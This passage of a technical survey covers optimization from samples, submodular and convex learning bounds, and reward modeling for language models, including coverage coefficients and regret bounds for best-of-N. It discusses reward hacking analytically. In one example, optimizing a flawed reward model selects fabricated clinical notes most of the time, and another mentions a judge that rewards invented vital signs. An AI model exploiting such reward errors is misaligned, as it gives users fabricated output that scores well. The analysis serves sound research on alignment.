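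The functions are still learnable, and the learner runs in polynomial time, unlike the one for set-coverage functions. For each element, it fits a linear function to the samples containing that element and treats the element as masking if the fit is exact. It then separates the remaining samples by whether the second or third rule produced them, and fits a linear function to those from the third. This takes on the order of n³ + n² log(2n/δ)/ε² samples.

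If a distribution often produces sets that follow the third rule, the learner will have enough examples to learn the rule, and an optimizer could use those examples too. The minimum is one of these sets, and if they are rare, mistakes about them hardly raise the average error.

### Convex functions

The hard convex functions also depend on a hidden partition, this time of the n coordinates. Qian and colleagues explain that samples don't reveal the part of the partition that determines the minimum. Learning these functions takes on the order of (n + log(1/δ))/(ε⁴δ) samples, which is only linear in the dimension. But finding a point meaningfully better than the center of the cube takes a number of samples exponential in the dimension. This result does not imply the submodular one, because the discrete version of these convex functions is not even approximately submodular.

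Qian and colleagues report that optimization from samples remains impossible even under two assumptions that make the function better behaved, Lipschitz continuity and strong convexity. A *Lipschitz continuous* function has a bounded slope, which rules out sudden drops between samples. A *strongly convex* function curves upward everywhere at least as fast as some fixed quadratic, which rules out long flat regions. Balkanski and Singer prove lower bounds for functions of both kinds.

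A bounded slope is not enough, partly because points in high dimensions tend to be far apart. Two random points in a 600-dimensional unit cube are typically about 10 apart, and a function with slope at most 1 could change by 10 over that distance. If all the function's values lie between 0 and 1, the slope limit alone therefore doesn't let us use the value at one point to narrow down the value at the other.

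Stronger assumptions can make the problem easy, and Balkanski and Singer also identify classes of convex functions and distributions for which polynomially many samples are enough. A quadratic function in 100 variables has 5,151 coefficients, so its exact values at 5,151 random points almost surely determine it everywhere, including at its minimum. Submodular functions with f(S) = f(N∖S) for every S can be minimized without any samples, because the inequality above makes the empty set and the full set minimizers.

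It can also be easier to detect that a lower minimum exists than to find it. *Exploratory distributions for convex functions* (Bubeck and Eldan, 2018) constructs a sampling distribution suited to a given Lipschitz convex function f. If a second such function is either identical to f or has a lower minimum, its noisy values at points drawn from this distribution are enough to tell which, but not necessarily to locate the lower minimum.

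### Why machine learning can minimize convex functions from data

Logistic regression, least squares and support vector machines all minimize convex functions using data, often successfully with thousands of variables. This may seem to contradict the convex result.

The difference is in what each data point reveals. In *stochastic convex optimization*, the goal is to minimize

F(x) = E over z of f(x, z),

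where z is a random data point and f(·, z) is a convex loss function. Someone who has observed z can calculate f(x, z) at any x. In optimization from samples, a data point reveals only the value of F at one random x.

Fitting a simple reward model is an example of stochastic convex optimization. Suppose the reward is θ·φ(y), where φ(y) lists numerical features of response y and θ is a vector of learned weights. The Bradley–Terry loss for a preference of y_w over y_l is −log σ(θ·(φ(y_w) − φ(y_l))), which is convex in θ. With 1,000 comparisons, a developer can calculate 1,000 losses for any θ and average them to estimate the expected loss F(θ). The estimate is about as accurate for weights nobody has tried as for any others. With 1,000 samples in the OPS sense, the developer would have the exact value of F for 1,000 random choices of θ and would have to infer F for every other θ.

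A conference reviewer of *Minimizing a Submodular Function from Samples* asked where people learn submodular functions from pairs of sets and values, since computer vision researchers use a different kind of data. The reviewer also found the separation between learning and minimizing "not very surprising", because PAC learning guarantees accuracy only on the training distribution. This is a fair description of the basic idea, but the theorem also shows that neither a cleverly chosen distribution nor an algorithm that never fits a model would overcome the limit.

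### A milder gap remains

The usual method in stochastic convex optimization is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which minimizes the average loss over the m observed data points. This average is a reliable estimate of the expected loss at any x fixed in advance, with a typical error proportional to 1/√m. But ERM uses the same data to choose x, so it may choose a point where the average happens to be too low.

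*Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) gives an example with convex losses of slope at most 1 on the unit ball in d dimensions. The example uses 2^(d/6) unit vectors, any two of which are at least 60 degrees apart. Each data point is assigned a random half of these vectors, and its loss is 1 at the vectors in that half and 1/2 at the others, so the true average loss at each vector is 3/4. The loss at the center of the ball is always 1/2, the minimum.

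With d = 600, there are 2¹⁰⁰ directions. The chance that none of 100 data points selects a particular direction is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but with so many directions, at least one remains unselected with probability 63%. The tip of an unselected direction has an average loss of 1/2 on the data, so it ties with the center as an empirical minimizer, but its true loss is 1/4 higher.

For a smaller error ε, suppose each data point selects each direction with probability 2ε. The true loss at a tip is then ε above the minimum, and it takes on the order of d/ε data points for every direction to appear. Ordinary sampling noise also makes at least 1/ε² data points necessary. *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff, 2023) proved that d/ε + 1/ε² data points, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough for every empirical minimizer to have error at most ε.

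They use coins to explain why the first term is d/ε and not d/ε². Telling a coin that lands heads 49% of the time from one at 51% takes thousands of flips, but telling 1% from 2% takes only hundreds. Detecting a bad x is like the second task. The proof measures how far each loss at x lies above its tangent at the true minimizer, a gap that is never negative. If the gap's true average is large enough, its average over many more than 1/ε data points is very unlikely to be small.

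The table compares three goals, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Goal | Data points needed | With d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the loss to within ε at every x | d/ε² | 10 billion |
| Make every empirical minimizer ε-optimal | d/ε + 1/ε² | 100 million |
| Find an ε-optimal x with a suitable algorithm | 1/ε² | 10,000 |

One suitable algorithm is stochastic gradient descent, which updates x using one data point at a time. Another is ERM with a penalty on the squared length of x. Feldman showed that penalizing the sum of the absolute values of x's coordinates instead does not remove the dependence on d.

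Feldman's lower bound shows only that *some* empirical minimizer does badly. An algorithm that always chose the center would do perfectly in his example. But Livni (2024) proved in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that ordinary gradient descent, which uses all the data at each step, can do as badly as the worst empirical minimizer when it uses standard settings. It can avoid the dependence on d by taking smaller steps, but then the number of steps must grow with the square of the number of data points.

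This gap is much smaller than the one in optimization from samples. The amount of data needed grows linearly with the dimension rather than exponentially, and a better algorithm removes the dependence on dimension.

### Fitting a reward and maximizing it

Reward modeling involves both kinds of problem. Fitting r̂ resembles stochastic convex optimization, because each comparison, such as the one between two answers about South Africa's president, gives a loss that the developer can calculate for any candidate reward model. The data have the same form when r̂ is a neural network, but the loss is not convex in the network's weights, so the guarantees above do not apply directly.

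Maximizing r̂ over responses resembles optimization from samples, with r* as the unknown function and responses as its inputs. The developer can calculate r̂ for any response but has information about r* only for the responses that people compared. The South Africa comparison gives no direct information about a third answer, so r̂'s score for that answer is a generalization from the responses in the data. A comparison is also less informative than an OPS sample because it gives a noisy preference between two responses rather than the exact value of either.

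## How accurate a learned objective must be

A learned objective is safe to maximize if it is accurate on every input. Suppose the learned function f̃ is always within a relative error β of the true function f. Let S̃ be the set that maximizes f̃, and S* the set that maximizes f. Then

f(S̃) ≥ f̃(S̃)/(1 + β) ≥ f̃(S*)/(1 + β) ≥ (1 − β)/(1 + β) · f(S*).

An error of 1% therefore loses at most about 2% of the maximum. The argument uses the accuracy of f̃ at only two sets, because f̃ only has to avoid overrating S̃ or underrating S* by much. But S̃ depends on the samples and nobody knows S*, so a guarantee requires either accuracy on some larger collection of sets or assumptions about f.

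### Accuracy on every set

Balkanski and colleagues call a function *recoverable* on a distribution D if an algorithm can use polynomially many samples from D to produce, with high probability, an f̃ such that

(1 − 1/n²)·f(S) ≤ f̃(S) ≤ (1 + 1/n²)·f(S) for every set S.

They prove that if a monotone submodular function is recoverable, running the greedy algorithm on f̃ achieves a 1 − 1/e − o(1) fraction of the true maximum, essentially the 63% that greedy guarantees when the function is known. For additive functions, where each element adds a fixed amount, the fraction is 1 − o(1).

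Efficient algorithms need the stricter error bound of 1/n², which is one part in a trillion for a million elements. With unlimited computing time, an algorithm could find the learned function's exact maximum, and an error of 1% would then lose only 2% of the achievable value. But a function within 1% of a submodular one need not be submodular itself, and finding its exact maximum may take an exhaustive search. Balkanski and colleagues point out that with errors of any fixed size, however small, efficient algorithms may be unable to guarantee much more than 1/√n of the maximum. Optimization from samples puts no limit on computing time, so an error of 1% everywhere would be good enough in that setting.

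Few classes of functions are known to be recoverable. Additive functions are recoverable if each sample includes each element independently and the smallest element value is not too small compared with the largest. Functions that depend on only a few of the n elements are also recoverable, because every combination of those few will appear in the samples. Set-coverage functions are not recoverable in general. If they were, the greedy algorithm would achieve a constant-factor approximation, which the impossibility theorem rules out.

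Optimization also doesn't require recoverability. Balkanski and colleagues show this with *unit-demand* functions, which give a set the value of its most valuable element, as for a buyer who wants only one house. Suppose there are 10,000 houses and each sample is a random set of 100. About 1% of samples contain the best house, and each of those has the highest possible value, so the buyer can choose the highest-valued sample. But a sample shows only the value of its best house. The chance that all 100 come from the less valuable half is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the samples give almost no information about those 5,000 houses. A learned function could be badly wrong about any set of them, and the buyer could still find an optimal set.

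### A limit on overlap

Assumptions about f can take the place of accuracy everywhere. In the newsletter example, the second newsletter from a bad group adds nobody, although it would reach 1,000 people on its own. *Curvature* measures how far this kind of overlap can go. A monotone submodular function has curvature c if

f(S ∪ {e}) − f(S) ≥ (1 − c)·f({e})

for every set S and every element e outside it. Additive functions have c = 0. With c = 0.5, an element always adds at least half of what it is worth alone. With c = 1 it may add nothing, as in the bad groups.

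Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2016), in *The Power of Optimization from Samples*, found the best ratio that any algorithm can guarantee when the samples are uniformly random sets within the budget. Up to a vanishing term, it is

(1 − c)/(1 + c − c²).

This is 100% at c = 0, 40% at c = 0.5, 9% at c = 0.9 and zero at c = 1.

Their algorithm estimates how much each element e adds, on average, to a random set R of k − 1 elements, without fitting a model of f. The estimate is the average value of the samples that have k elements and include e, minus the average value of the samples that have k − 1 elements and leave e out. The algorithm collects the k elements with the highest estimates into a set S and returns either S or a random set, whichever it estimates to be worth more.

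The random set is there because the optimal elements may look weak on average. That can happen only if random sets already provide much of what the optimal elements offer, in which case a random set is a good choice too. In symbols, with S* the optimal set and f(R) the average value of a random one,

f(S) ≥ (1 − c) · (total average gain of the elements of S)
≥ (1 − c) · (total average gain of the elements of S*)
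≥ (1 − c) · (f(S*) − c·f(R)).

The first line follows from curvature and diminishing returns, and the second from the way the algorithm chose S. The third holds because the gains of the optimal elements add up to at least f(R ∪ S*) − f(R), and by curvature R adds at least (1 − c)·f(R) to S*. So if a random set is worth a fraction x of the maximum, the algorithm gets the larger of x and (1 − c)(1 − cx). The worst case is when the two are equal, at x = (1 − c)/(1 + c − c²).

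To show that no algorithm does better, Balkanski and colleagues hide the n^(1/3) optimal elements in a larger group of elements that look the same in every sample but are worth less in combination. Nearly everything else is filler, so a random sample contains at most log n elements from this group, too few to tell the optimal elements from the rest of the group.

Even with moderate curvature (c = 0.5), an algorithm that has only samples gets 40% of the maximum, compared with 79% for a greedy algorithm that can query the value of any set. The sample-based algorithm also needs c as an input, and Balkanski and colleagues show that c cannot be learned from the samples.

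Curvature is a demanding assumption because its definition covers every set and every element. If every subscriber to one newsletter also subscribes to at least one other, that newsletter adds nothing to a campaign that uses all the others, and c is 1. A single redundant element makes the guarantee empty, even if overlap is slight everywhere else.

An efficient algorithm can also tolerate a less accurate objective when the curvature c is known to be small. *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions* (2024) proves that a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve (1 − c)·((1 − ε)/(1 + ε))² of the optimum when f̃ is within a constant relative error ε of f everywhere. With c = 0.5 and an error of 1%, the guarantee is 48%.

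### Records that list the covered items

Structured samples, which list the items each set covered, allow a constant-factor approximation without any limit on overlap. *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* requires three things of the sampling distribution: every sample must fit the budget k, every element must appear with at least inverse-polynomial probability, and elements must be negatively correlated, which roughly means that including one makes the others less likely. Uniformly random sets of k elements meet all three conditions.

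The algorithm treats an element as covering exactly the items that appear in every record containing that element. If three past campaigns used the same newsletter, and only two towns were reached in all three, it lists those two towns as the newsletter's coverage. The list always includes every item the element covers, but it may also include items the element doesn't cover.

These extras are mostly harmless. If an item is often missing from samples, with enough records it will be missing from at least one that contains the element, and the algorithm will remove it from the list. With high probability, the only extras left are items that nearly every sample covers, so any single sample T₁ will very probably cover all of them. Let T₂ be the set with the highest apparent value, as computed from the lists. That apparent value is then at most f(T₁) + f(T₂), so choosing T₁ or T₂ by coin flip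 gives, on average, at least half of it.

Since the coverage computed from the lists is never below the true coverage, this is at least half of the true maximum if the algorithm has unlimited time to find T₂. An efficient algorithm gets about 32%, half of greedy's 63%. For some distributions that meet the three conditions, no algorithm can guarantee more than half. For uniformly random sets of exactly k elements, though, the factor of one half almost disappears under mild conditions on the size of the problem.

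No constant-factor guarantee is possible if any of the three conditions is dropped. The samples have to fit the budget, for example, because newsletter campaigns large enough to reach everybody would all have records listing the same people.

### Accuracy along the optimizer's path

An optimizer looks at only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. With a million elements and a budget of ten, greedy evaluates about ten million sets, while there are more than 10⁵³ sets of ten. Qian and colleagues therefore ask for accuracy only at the inputs that the optimizer visits. They call a class of functions *algorithm-dependent learnable* with respect to an algorithm A if, for every f in the class, polynomially many samples are enough to produce, with high probability, an f̃ such that

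(1 − β)·f(x) ≤ f̃(x) ≤ (1 + β)·f(x) for every x that A evaluates when it runs on f̃.

Their proof for greedy adds an allowance for error to each step of the standard proof. Let X be the current set and X′ the set after the next addition. The standard proof compares X′ with the sets formed by adding one optimal element to X. Greedy evaluates f̃ on all of these sets, so the condition guarantees that f̃ is accurate there. And since X′ had the highest learned value of all the sets considered, none of the alternatives can be truly worth more than (1 + β)/(1 − β) times f(X′). Writing ρ for (1 − β)/(1 + β) and OPT for the maximum, the standard argument then gives

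f(X′) ≥ ρ · [(1 − 1/k)·f(X) + (1/k)·OPT].

With β = 0, this is the usual statement that each step closes at least 1/k of the gap. Otherwise the guarantee shrinks by a factor of ρ at every step, and after k steps it is

(ρ/k)/(1 − ρ(1 − 1/k)) · (1 − ρᵏ(1 − 1/k)ᵏ).

The table gives this guarantee as a share of the maximum.

| Relative error β on the path | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
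| 0 | 65% | 63% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 65% | 58% | 32% |
| 1% | 59% | 31% | 5% |

The guarantee is weaker for large budgets k because the error β is relative to the value of the whole set, while the greedy algorithm chooses each element by how much it would add. When 100 elements contribute about equally, each is worth 1% of the total, so a 1% error can hide the difference between a useful element and a useless one. In practice, β has to be well below 1/k.

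Qian and colleagues prove similar results for two other algorithms. One is local search, which adds or removes single elements and applies to submodular functions that are not monotone. With 1,000 elements, an error of 0.1% lowers its guarantee from a third of the maximum to about 14%. The other is gradient descent on a convex function, which never uses the function's values, so the condition is that the learned gradient be within ζ of the true one at every step. If the domain has diameter D, the true gradient has length at most G, and the algorithm takes T steps, the result is within

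(G + ζ)·D/√T + ζ·D

of the minimum. With D = G = 1 and ζ = 0.05, 10,000 steps bring the error down to about 0.06. More steps shrink the first term but never the second.

The optimizer's path depends on f̃, so nobody knows where f̃ must be accurate until they have fitted it and run the optimizer. In the newsletter example, if f̃ identifies the wrong group as the good one, greedy buys at least seven newsletters from that group. The predicted reach is 10,000 people, but the actual reach is at most about 4,000. The condition therefore fails, however well f̃ predicts past campaigns.

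The definition correctly identifies where accuracy matters, but it doesn't make that accuracy easier to obtain. No learning method can meet the condition for set-coverage functions in general with β as small as 1/k. If one could, greedy would guarantee about 32% of the maximum, which the impossibility theorem rules out.

Qian and colleagues call the link between their theorems and the practical method they propose "motivational rather than a formal implication", since the true path is not available from a fixed dataset. Their method builds artificial paths from the data. Each path starts at a low-scoring design and moves between similar designs, mostly in the direction where an ensemble of ten fitted models predicts improvement. When the models disagree more, the choice of direction is more random. A generative model trained on the most successful paths then extends them toward scores higher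 than any in the data.

The method was tested on five Design-Bench tasks involving robot shapes, superconducting materials and DNA sequences. In each task, an algorithm receives a fixed set of designs with their scores and proposes 128 new ones. The method had the best average rank among 25 methods, 3.1 compared with 4.8 for the runner-up. It had the highest average score on two of the tasks, but on one of them its lead was 0.674 to 0.673, far less than the variation between runs.

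These results are encouraging but do not test the theory directly. The benchmark scores a method by the best of its 128 designs under the true objective, so a method can score well without identifying which of its designs is good. The results also show that the danger of optimizing a fitted model varies widely between tasks. On a task to design a four-legged robot, plain gradient ascent on a fitted model produced a best score of 0.273, while the best design in the data scored 0.565. On the task with the shorter DNA sequences, it reached 0.969, compared with 0.439 in the data.

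### Choosing among fresh draws

If an optimizer's options are drawn from the same distribution as its training samples, it cannot choose anything outside that distribution. Rosenfeld and colleagues call this task *distributional optimization from samples*. After seeing labeled samples from D, the algorithm receives m new draws from D without their values and must pick one. A function class meets their definition with factor α if, for every distribution D and with probability at least 1 − ε over the new draws, the chosen draw's value is at least α times the highest value among the m. As m grows, the task approaches ordinary optimization from samples.

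A PMAC learner solves this task in the obvious way, by picking the draw with the highest predicted value. If every prediction in the batch is within a factor c of the truth, the pick is worth at least 1/c of the best draw. But this requires *all* m predictions to be good at once. If each fails independently with probability η, all of them are good with probability (1 − η)ᵐ. For this to be at least 1 − ε, the failure rate must satisfy

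η ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/m),

which is roughly ε/m. With 100 draws and ε = 0.05, the learner may fail on only about 0.05% of inputs. A model that fails on 1% of them, which most developers would consider accurate, misjudges at least one of 100 draws with probability 63%.

A misjudged draw doesn't always lead to a bad pick, since underrating a mediocre option does no harm. In the clinical notes example, the chance of a bad pick was the full 63% because the reward model overrated every note it misjudged. Best-of-N sampling is this kind of selection for a single prompt, with N in place of m, so under this argument doubling N halves the tolerable failure rate.

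Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that in the worst case the learner needs at least as much data as this failure rate implies. Their example has many equally likely sets, one of which is valuable, while the rest are all worth the same small amount. For 100 draws and ε = 0.05, the example has about 1,950 sets. A learner that predicts the small amount for every set is wrong about only one of them. But there is a 5% chance that the valuable set is among the 100 draws, and a learner whose samples did not include it cannot pick it out. The learner needs about 5,800 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

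Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the converse, that any algorithm able to choose well between *two* draws can be turned into a PMAC learner. This is more surprising, because choosing well looks easier than predicting values. To predict a new set's value, they compare the set with many samples of known value and base the prediction on the most valuable sample it beats, much like weighing an object against known weights on a balance. The two tasks are therefore equivalent, apart from an arbitrarily small loss in the factor.

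They tried the idea on Twitter data, where the options do come from outside. The task was to pick, from a batch of 100 to 500 hashtags, the one that would spread furthest, given the first 5 to 15 active users to share each. A model trained directly to make this choice did better than linear regression and a general-purpose PMAC learner. Larger batches contain better hashtags but also more that a model can misjudge. As the batch grew, the directly trained model's picks steadily improved, while those of most other methods stayed level or got worse.

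### When a good response can be picked out

Language models add some structure that this equivalence ignores. The candidates are all responses to the same prompt, and it is often enough to pick an acceptable one. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) shows exactly when finite data make this possible.

In this setting, every response to a prompt is either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0), and the true reward function belongs to a known class 𝓡. On almost every prompt, the reference policy gives a good response with probability at least γ. The learner sees m prompts, each with k responses from the reference policy, and learns which responses are good. It then receives a new prompt with k new responses and has to pick a good one. The class is *alignment learnable* if, for any desired reliability, some finite k and m are enough to do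 this, whatever the true reward function in 𝓡, the distribution of prompts and the reference policy.

Whether a class 𝓡 of reward functions is alignment learnable depends on how many independent preferences it can express. Take d triples, each consisting of a prompt and two responses to it. 𝓡 *shatters* them if, for each of the 2ᵈ ways of choosing one response from each triple as the winner, some reward function in 𝓡 makes all the winners good and all the losers bad. The *alignment dimension* of 𝓡 is the largest d for which 𝓡 shatters some collection of d triples, or infinity if there is no largest. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is alignment learnable if and only if its alignment dimension is finite.

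Suppose a response y is good when θ·φ(y) exceeds some threshold, where φ(y) is a vector of p numerical features of the response and θ is an unknown vector of weights. If y₁ is good and y₀ is bad, then θ·(φ(y₁) − φ(y₀)) must be positive. In a shattered collection, every combination of signs must be possible for these differences, which requires them to be linearly independent. At most p vectors of length p can be linearly independent, so the alignment dimension of this class is at most p. By contrast, a class that contains every possible reward function on infinitely many prompts has infinite dimension, and the learner can infer nothing about the prompts it hasn't seen from those it has.

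### Why a finite dimension is enough

The learner in the proof compares responses instead of scoring them. It takes a random pair of responses for each training prompt, discards the pairs in which both are good or both are bad, and learns from the remaining pairs to tell which response is better. For a new prompt, it compares every pair of candidates and returns the candidate that wins the most comparisons.

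This tournament cannot fail if every comparison between a good and a bad response is right. Suppose the batch has B bad responses. Each good response beats all of them, so it has at least B wins. A bad response can beat only the other bad ones, so it has at most B − 1 wins. These bounds hold however the comparisons between two good or two bad responses turn out.

The batch has to contain a good response, and k ≥ (1/γ)·ln(2/ε) ensures this with probability at least 1 − ε/2. If one response in ten is good and ε is 0.05, then 37 candidates are enough. They form 666 pairs, and for the other half of ε to cover them all, the learner may get at most about 0.004% of random pairs wrong. In this proof the allowed error rate falls with the *square* of the number of candidates, because the tournament uses every pair. The number of training prompts needed is, up to logarithmic factors,

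(k²/ε)·(d + log(1/δ)).

For the other direction, Hanneke and colleagues start from a shattered collection of at least 4mk² pairs and choose the winner of each pair by coin flip. The training data include examples from at most mk of these pairs. At least three quarters of the time, all the candidates for a new prompt come from pairs the learner has never seen, and in those cases its pick is bad half the time. If the dimension is infinite, such a collection exists for any m and k, so no amount of data is enough.

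### Choosing well without predicting well

The alignment dimension can be finite even when the reward is not learnable. In one of Hanneke and colleagues' examples, each prompt has two possible responses. The first is always good, while the second is good on some prompts and bad on others, with no pattern, so no finite amount of data is enough to predict whether it is good on a new prompt. The selector doesn't need to predict this, because it can return the first response whenever the batch contains it. If the batch contains only the second response, that response is very probably good, since the batch very probably contains a good response. The alignment dimension in this example is zero, and the selector needs no training data.

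Fitting a reward model can fail on this easy problem. A model that agrees with all the training data may also rate the second response as good on every new prompt. The two responses then tie, and a selector that breaks ties the wrong way returns the second, bad response whenever both are available.

This is consistent with the proof by Rosenfeld and colleagues that anyone who can choose well can also predict well. Their argument compares a new input with arbitrary samples of known value. Best-of-N has an easier task, because it compares only responses to the same prompt, never responses to different prompts. The guarantee here also relies on the reference policy to produce a good response.

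In a second example, the responses to each prompt are numbered and are good up to an unknown cutoff, which varies from prompt to prompt. The lowest-numbered response in a batch is good if any of them is. But suppose the reference policy produces only the two responses on either side of the cutoff. If there are many possible cutoffs, a model that labels responses as good or bad before seeing the batch will be wrong about half the time. A numerical score that decreases with the response's number would solve this example, but Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether learning a score and then maximizing it is enough in general. A more cautious rule picks a response only if every reward function consistent with the data rates it as good. This rule works here but fails in a third example, where there may be no such response.

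### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes that the true reward function is in the class and that every label is correct. It does not cover annotators who systematically prefer longer answers, or a judge that rewards invented vital signs. It also assumes that the learner sees a good-or-bad label for each of k responses per prompt, while preference data usually contain just one comparison per prompt. Hanneke and colleagues suspect that the same dimension is still decisive with only one labeled response per prompt, but they have not proved it.

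A finite alignment dimension guarantees little in practice for large neural networks. A reward model stored in L bits can represent at most 2ᴸ reward functions, so its alignment dimension is at most L and the theorem implies that it is learnable. But a model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has L = 128 billion. With that value for d, the theorem would require more training prompts than anyone could label. If reward models do well with far less data, the reason is that real prompts and responses have regularities that a worst-case dimension ignores.

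The result also covers only selection. Training a policy with reinforcement learning changes which responses the model produces, and the theorem does not apply to responses that the reference policy would almost never give. Even for selection, a single number γ can describe the reference policy only because every response is either good or bad. Graded rewards have no fixed line between good and bad, and Hanneke and colleagues identify how to measure the quality of the reference policy as the main obstacle to extending their theorem to preferences. Existing work on that case instead measures how much probability the reference policy gives to the responses that a better policy would produce.

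## How policy coverage turns average error into a bound on regret

A reward model that is accurate on average for responses from π_ref can be much less accurate for another policy, depending on how much more often that policy gives the responses that the reward model misjudges. With the prompt x fixed and left out of the notation, the *coverage coefficient* of π is

C = E over y drawn from π of π(y)/π_ref(y).

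C is 1 when the two policies are identical and larger otherwise, so a large C means poor coverage. Suppose π gives only one kind of response, but keeps π_ref's relative probabilities among responses of that kind. If π_ref gives that kind with probability p, then C = 1/p, so C is 4 when p is 1/4 and 100 when p is 1/100. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) calls a coefficient of this type an "amplification factor" for the reward model's error.

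Requiring C to be finite is much weaker than requiring it to be small. π_ref has *full support* if it could produce every possible response. Language models nearly meet this condition, since they normally give every next token at least some probability. But if π always gives a response that π_ref gives once in a trillion draws, C is a trillion. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, assume full support in their theorems and warn that it does not imply good statistical coverage.

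C also differs from the KL divergence in that C averages the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), while the KL divergence averages its logarithm. The KL divergence is never more than log C, so a small C guarantees a small KL divergence, but C can be large even when the KL divergence is small. Suppose π copies π_ref 99% of the time and otherwise gives one particular response that π_ref would give once in ten billion draws. The KL divergence is about 0.17, less than best-of-2 sampling typically produces, while C is about a million. If that one response could be disastrous, the risk would not show up in the KL divergence. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, however, a response that π gives 1% of the time can lower the average reward by at most 0.01, so the danger is much smaller than C suggests.

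### From average error to regret

Let Δ(y) = r̂(y) − r*(y) be the reward model's error on response y. Its average size under π is also a weighted average under π_ref:

E over π of |Δ(y)| = E over π_ref of (π(y)/π_ref(y))·|Δ(y)|.

This step is a *change of measure*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The root-mean-square of Δ under π_ref is ε_RM. The mean square of the ratio under π_ref is C, because averaging the squared ratio over π_ref is the same as averaging the ratio over π. The reward model therefore misjudges the average reward of π by at most

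√C · ε_RM.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε_RM is 0.1. At C = 4 the bound is 0.2, so a policy with an average learned reward of 0.8 has an average true reward of at least 0.6. At C = 25 the bound is 0.5. At C = 100 it is 1, which rules nothing out because two numbers between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1. Any policy with a KL divergence above 4.6 from π_ref has C above 100. C can easily be far higher for long responses. If each of 500 tokens is 5% more likely under π than under π_ref, the whole response is about 40 billion times as likely.

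The bound can be close to exact. In the clinical notes example, the reward model is off by 2 on 1% of notes, so ε_RM is 0.2. Best-of-100 returns a fabricated note 63% of the time, which gives C = 40.3 and a bound of 1.270. The reward model overrates this policy by 1.268. Cauchy–Schwarz is exact when the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) is proportional to the error, which is nearly true here because the search favors the notes that the reward model gets wrong.

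To bound regret, let π̂ be the policy that optimization returns and π* the policy to compare it with. The regret is the sum of three amounts: how much r̂ underrates π*, how much higher π* scores than π̂ under r̂, and how much r̂ overrates π̂. If π̂ scores at least as high as π*, the middle amount is zero or less, so

regret ≤ (√C(π*) + √C(π̂)) · ε_RM.

An error that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels out of this sum, so we can subtract it before calculating ε_RM. This is useful for Bradley–Terry rewards, which are defined only up to a constant for each prompt.

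The developer can keep C(π*) small by choosing a comparison policy close to π_ref, but the formula does not limit C(π̂). *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025), a survey of reinforcement learning from fixed datasets, distinguishes *all-policy coverage*, which limits the ratio for every policy, from *single-policy coverage*, which limits it for one. All-policy coverage is impractical for text, because C is enormous for a policy that always gives π_ref's least likely response. A useful guarantee therefore needs an optimizer that keeps π̂ close to π_ref, for example by penalizing its χ² divergence from π_ref, which is C − 1 in the usual definition.

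### No algorithm can avoid the loss

Maximizing r̂ may not be the best use of an imperfect reward model, but Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that every method has a similar worst case. Fix a prompt and any reference policy, and choose a number C* between 16 and the largest coverage coefficient that any policy can have. For every algorithm that has access to π_ref and r̂ but not to r*, there is some r̂ with root-mean-square error at most ε_RM, some r*, and some comparison policy with coefficient at most C*, for which

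regret ≥ ¼ · √(C* · ε_RM²).

With ε_RM = 0.1 and C* = 100, that is a regret of at least 0.25.

Suppose π_ref gives each of 100 responses with probability 1%. One of them is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, but the reward model scores them all 0, so its error ε_RM is √0.01 = 0.1. A policy that always gives the valuable response has C = 100. An algorithm can't tell which response that is, even with unlimited computing time, so if the valuable one is chosen at random, the algorithm's average regret is 0.99.

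Huang and colleagues also use a reward model that scores everything 0, and they choose r* to suit whatever policy π̂ the algorithm returns. If π̂ has moved far from π_ref, with a coefficient above C*/8, they make r* low on the responses that π̂ has made more common, so staying at π_ref would have been better. If π̂ has stayed closer, they make r* high on responses that a policy further from π_ref would give more often. The condition C* ≥ 16 comes from the first case. In this proof r* may take any real value, although the paper otherwise keeps rewards within a fixed range. The example with 100 responses keeps rewards within such a range.

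This theorem is the reward-model counterpart of the impossibility result for optimization from samples. In both results, the available information is consistent with several possible true functions that have different optima, and the hard function is chosen after the sampling distribution. The 100 responses correspond to the blocks of a hard set-coverage function in which only one block is good.

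But the loss for reward models grows gradually. If π_ref has four equally likely responses instead of 100, then with an ε_RM of 0.1 the hidden one can be worth only 0.2 more than the others, and the average regret is 0.15. Halving ε_RM halves the regret. Optimization from samples, by contrast, guarantees no fixed fraction of the maximum as the problem grows.

The coverage coefficient C helps explain the difference. Suppose the newsletter company has records of random campaigns of ten newsletters out of a million. A policy that always buys the good group then has a C above 10⁵³, so ε_RM would have to be about 10⁻²⁸ to keep √C·ε_RM at 0.1. For the hard functions in the theorem, the chance of sampling anything like the optimum is smaller than one over any polynomial, so C grows faster than any polynomial, and polynomially many samples cannot make up for that growth.

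*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) shows that for every learner, there is some problem on which its expected regret is at least (R_max/48)·√(C·d/N) plus another term proportional to √C. Here N is the number of samples used to learn the reward, R_max is the largest possible reward, and d reflects the complexity of the class of rewards. If C quadruples, keeping the first term constant takes four times as much data. The second term does not contain N, so more data cannot reduce it. The bound holds even if the learner knows π_ref and the class of possible rewards.

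These worst-case results allow r* to be any function that fits the stated error, but a real reward model may generalize sensibly to responses that π_ref rarely gives. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality, in which case their bounds are conservative.

### How many candidates best-of-N should draw

Best-of-N sampling limits its own coverage coefficient. It can return a response only if the response is among the N draws, which has a probability of at most N·π_ref(y). The ratio to π_ref is therefore never above N, so C is at most N and the reward model misjudges the resulting policy by at most √N·ε_RM. (If all scores differ and no single response is common, C is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2.)
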